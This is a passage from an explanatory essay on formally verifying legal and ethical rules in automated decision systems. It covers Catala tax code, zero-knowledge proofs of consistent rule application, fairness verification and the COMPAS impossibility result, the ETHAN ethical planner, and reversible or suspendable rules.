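According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the French public finance administration has used Catala to code parts of its tax law. AI models have also started to translate law into code. The system in *Law And Order* (2026) turns tax forms into programs and compares every intermediate value with a known correct one to find where repairs are needed. The evidence for such systems is still narrow. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) lists several evaluations that cover a single tax year, although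 tax law changes constantly and sometimes retroactively.

Even a simple statute requires interpretation. The US provision mentions "2 years", which Catala does not accept as a length of time because years differ in length, so the programmer has to write 730 days and find a legal basis for it. Merigoux and colleagues also limit their method to laws that amount to a calculation, which excludes questions such as whether a parent claimed an allowance in good faith.

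### The same rule for everyone

An official could announce a fair rule and quietly apply a harsher one to some people. Publishing the program could guard against this, but it might also expose private data or show tax cheats how to avoid an audit. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) propose using cryptography to prove what they call procedural regularity, meaning that an agency announces a set of rules and applies them consistently in each case.

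The agency starts by computing a short code from its rule and a secret random number, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the agency can't in practice find a second rule with the same code. For each person, the agency then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is roughly:

```
there are a rule r and a random number k such that
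    code(r, k) = the published code
    r(this person's data) = this person's decision
```

Everyone checks their proof against the same published code, so they all know the agency used one rule, fixed in advance. An official who made up a special rule for one neighbourhood could not produce valid proofs for its residents.

However, the rule itself may mention neighbourhoods. An agency can fix the rule "Refuse everyone from this postcode" in advance and apply it with perfect consistency. The proof also takes each person's data as given. If the agency behind Robodebt had used this method, it could have issued every false debt with a valid proof that it had averaged that person's income in the same way as everybody else's. *Accountable Algorithms*, Microsoft's summary of a talk by Kroll, describes the proofs as evidence for a "political, legal, or social oversight process", which still has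 to judge the rule.

The amount of computation required has also limited the method. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarized related work in which the owner of a learned model proves facts about its training without revealing the data. The researchers had not yet gone beyond logistic regression, a simple statistical method with far fewer parameters than most neural networks.

*Mechanizing Typed Regulatory Actions for Security Tokens* (Kim, 2026) formalises the actions that authorities can take against digital securities, such as freezing or confiscating them. It then describes two possible worlds, one in which the person who receives the securities is the rightful owner and one in which they are not. The verified program gets identical inputs in both worlds, so it does the same thing in both, and its behaviour cannot show whether the recipient is the rightful owner. The proof of this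 theorem in Isabelle takes one line, but the theorem is worth stating because an agency might otherwise present a verified confiscation as a lawful one.

### Two applicants who differ in one respect

A rule that everyone faces equally can still discriminate. Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment. In its simplest form, it concerns people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as sex:

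```
for all applicants x and x′ who differ only in sex:
    decision(x) = decision(x′)
```

The rule that two applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute must get the same decision is a hyperproperty, like the secrecy of a password, because it compares two runs of the program. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) checks a version of this rule by giving a solver two copies of the same network. The solver searches for two such applicants who get different decisions, with the network confident in its answer. If no such pair exists, the network is fair in this sense.

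*NNV3* (2026) reports tests on two tiny neural networks, with 24 and 50 hidden units, trained on US census data. For 87% to 89% of the people sampled, the tool proved in less than a second per person that changing the sensitive attribute alone would not change the network's output. For the rest, the network may have been unfair, or the tool's bounds may have been too loose for a proof. The tool proved this for a smaller share of people when it also allowed small differences in other attributes.

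*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out that verifying an unfair network doesn't make it fairer. It proposes a training method designed to produce networks that come with a fairness certificate.

Somebody still has to decide which differences between people should not matter. Suppose a lender's network ignores sex but refuses everyone who has taken a career break. If the list of sensitive attributes includes sex but not career breaks, the network passes the test, though most of the people it refuses may be mothers. If the engineer adds career breaks to the list, it fails. A tool can check either list, but the lender might argue that career breaks help predict whether someone can repay, and the mothers might argue that a break should not count against them.

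### When two fairness tests conflict

Other definitions of fairness compare groups, and some of them are incompatible. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that this equal accuracy largely explains the disparity ProPublica found.

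Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p | Base rate | Share of the group who reoffend |
| PPV | Positive predictive value | Share of those rated high risk who reoffend |
| FNR | False negative rate | Share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk |
| FPR | False positive rate | Share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk |

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool rates a share 1 − FNR of them as high risk. Call these the true positives (TP), and call the non-reoffenders it rates high risk the false positives (FP). Then:

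```
TP  = p × N × (1 − FNR)
PPV = TP / (TP + FP),   so   FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

FPR = FP / ((1 − p) × N)
    = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)
```

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The exception is a tool that makes no false positives at all. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

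| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Someone in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as someone in group B who would not reoffend. To lower group A's false positive rate to 0.05 without changing the PPV, the tool would have to miss 80% of that group's reoffenders. Alternatively, both groups could have a false positive rate of 0.05 and a false negative rate of 0.2, but then a high-risk rating would be right 94% of the time in group A and 80% of the time in group B.

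In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 defendants in one Florida county, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. With equal PPVs and false negative rates, the formula gives black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than white ones. The base rates depend on which offences the authorities detect. If police watch one group more closely, that may account for part of the difference in base rates.

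A verifier can certify that a tool has equal PPVs or that it has equal error rates. Checking this for past cases only requires counting, but checking it for future cases also requires assumptions about who will come before the courts. The verifier can't determine which equality matters more. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice depends partly on what a high-risk rating leads to. A false positive does serious harm if the rating results in a longer sentence, but some agencies use such ratings to decide who gets extra support.

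### Proofs about a machine's priorities

Some researchers have built ethical principles into a machine and verified that the machine follows them. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) considers machines such as unmanned vehicles, which sometimes have only bad options. In their system, ETHAN, a planner proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate. A separate program, the agent, then chooses a plan using a policy that ranks the plans by those violations.

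Suppose an unmanned aircraft is losing power. It can land on a road, where it may hit people; in a field of sheep; or in a lake, where it will sink. If the policy puts people first, animals second and the aircraft last, the agent chooses the lake.

The researchers used model checking to verify the agent. One result, as summarised in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), is that the agent selects a plan that violates a principle only if all other available plans are worse. "Worse" here means worse according to the policy. If an engineer reversed the ranking, the agent would choose the road to save the aircraft, and the property would still hold.

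The result also depends on the agent's information. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) says that the agent never carries out a plan that it "knows" is unethical if it has an ethical one. If the planner overlooks some swimmers in the lake, the aircraft may hit them without violating the theorem. ETHAN's designers also used the ranking only in exceptional circumstances. They assumed that the machine behaves ethically in normal operation, which other tests or proofs would have to establish. The theorem covers the agent's choice among the plans it receives, which is a small part of what the aircraft does.

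*Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying an AI's ethical properties throughout its development, a process it compares to raising a child, and lets the developers decide which principles take priority. It also describes work by Priya and Rao, who applied a logic of obligations over time to COMPAS and to a system that predicts loan outcomes. Both projects extend what can be proved, but people still choose the obligations and their order of priority.

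Developers can check a ranking by asking experts. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) mentions an "ethical Turing test", in which researchers compare a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. This could reveal that a policy ranks aircraft above people. The test is less helpful when ethicists disagree, which is when a developer would most like an answer.

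### Testing, contesting and suspending a rule

People will sometimes choose the wrong ranking, exception or definition of fairness, so it matters whether anyone can find and correct the mistake. An impact assessment tries to find it before the rule takes effect, by estimating what the rule will do to the people it covers. Part of this estimate can be computed quickly when the rule has a formal version. The compiled Catala program for family benefits takes about half a millisecond per household, so a ministry could run it on a million households in under nine minutes and count how many would lose money.

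The households used to test a rule have to resemble the real ones. A trial of Robodebt on people with steady wages would have found no false debts, even though the scheme produced many for casual workers. Someone also has to act on the findings, and Robodebt continued long after the Ombudsman suggested testing a large sample.

Appeals find mistakes, but they may leave the rule as it was. Mr S, the Australian security guard, cleared only his own debt, and the Dutch parents' victories in the lower courts did not change how the tax office treated everyone else. This evidence comes from inquiries into disasters, so it can't show how often appeals lead an agency to drop a bad rule before it causes a scandal.

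An agency could treat each successful appeal as a counterexample to the rule. If a review finds that someone owes nothing, their case becomes a test that any later version of the rule has to pass. The agency could also review a random sample of decisions, because people who are ill, ashamed or afraid of officials may never appeal.

Suspending a rule limits its harm while people argue about it. The British government and Ofqual abandoned the model's grades four days after publishing them. Students had all received their results on the same day, so the protests began immediately. The Australian department paused Robodebt but restarted it without changing the averaging.

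Engineers can prove that a program sends no more demands after an official suspends the rule, which is an ordinary safety property to prove. They can also prove that the program can undo what it has done. In Kim's model, an authority can reverse a freeze, a seizure or a restriction, but not a confiscation or a liquidation. The theorems guarantee that a successful reversal restores the recorded earlier state, but no program can give back a home that a family had to sell in the meantime. A government that is unsure of a rule could therefore begin with reversible steps, such as recording a possible debt without collecting it.

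A project is easiest to stop before anyone uses the system. Calinescu and colleagues want developers to cancel a project if the people involved can't agree on the system's rules, or if following the rules would require an ability that nobody can build or afford. They count cancellation as a positive outcome. In the case of the care robot, developers would cancel the project if nobody could make the robot reliably recognise that a person on the floor is unconscious.
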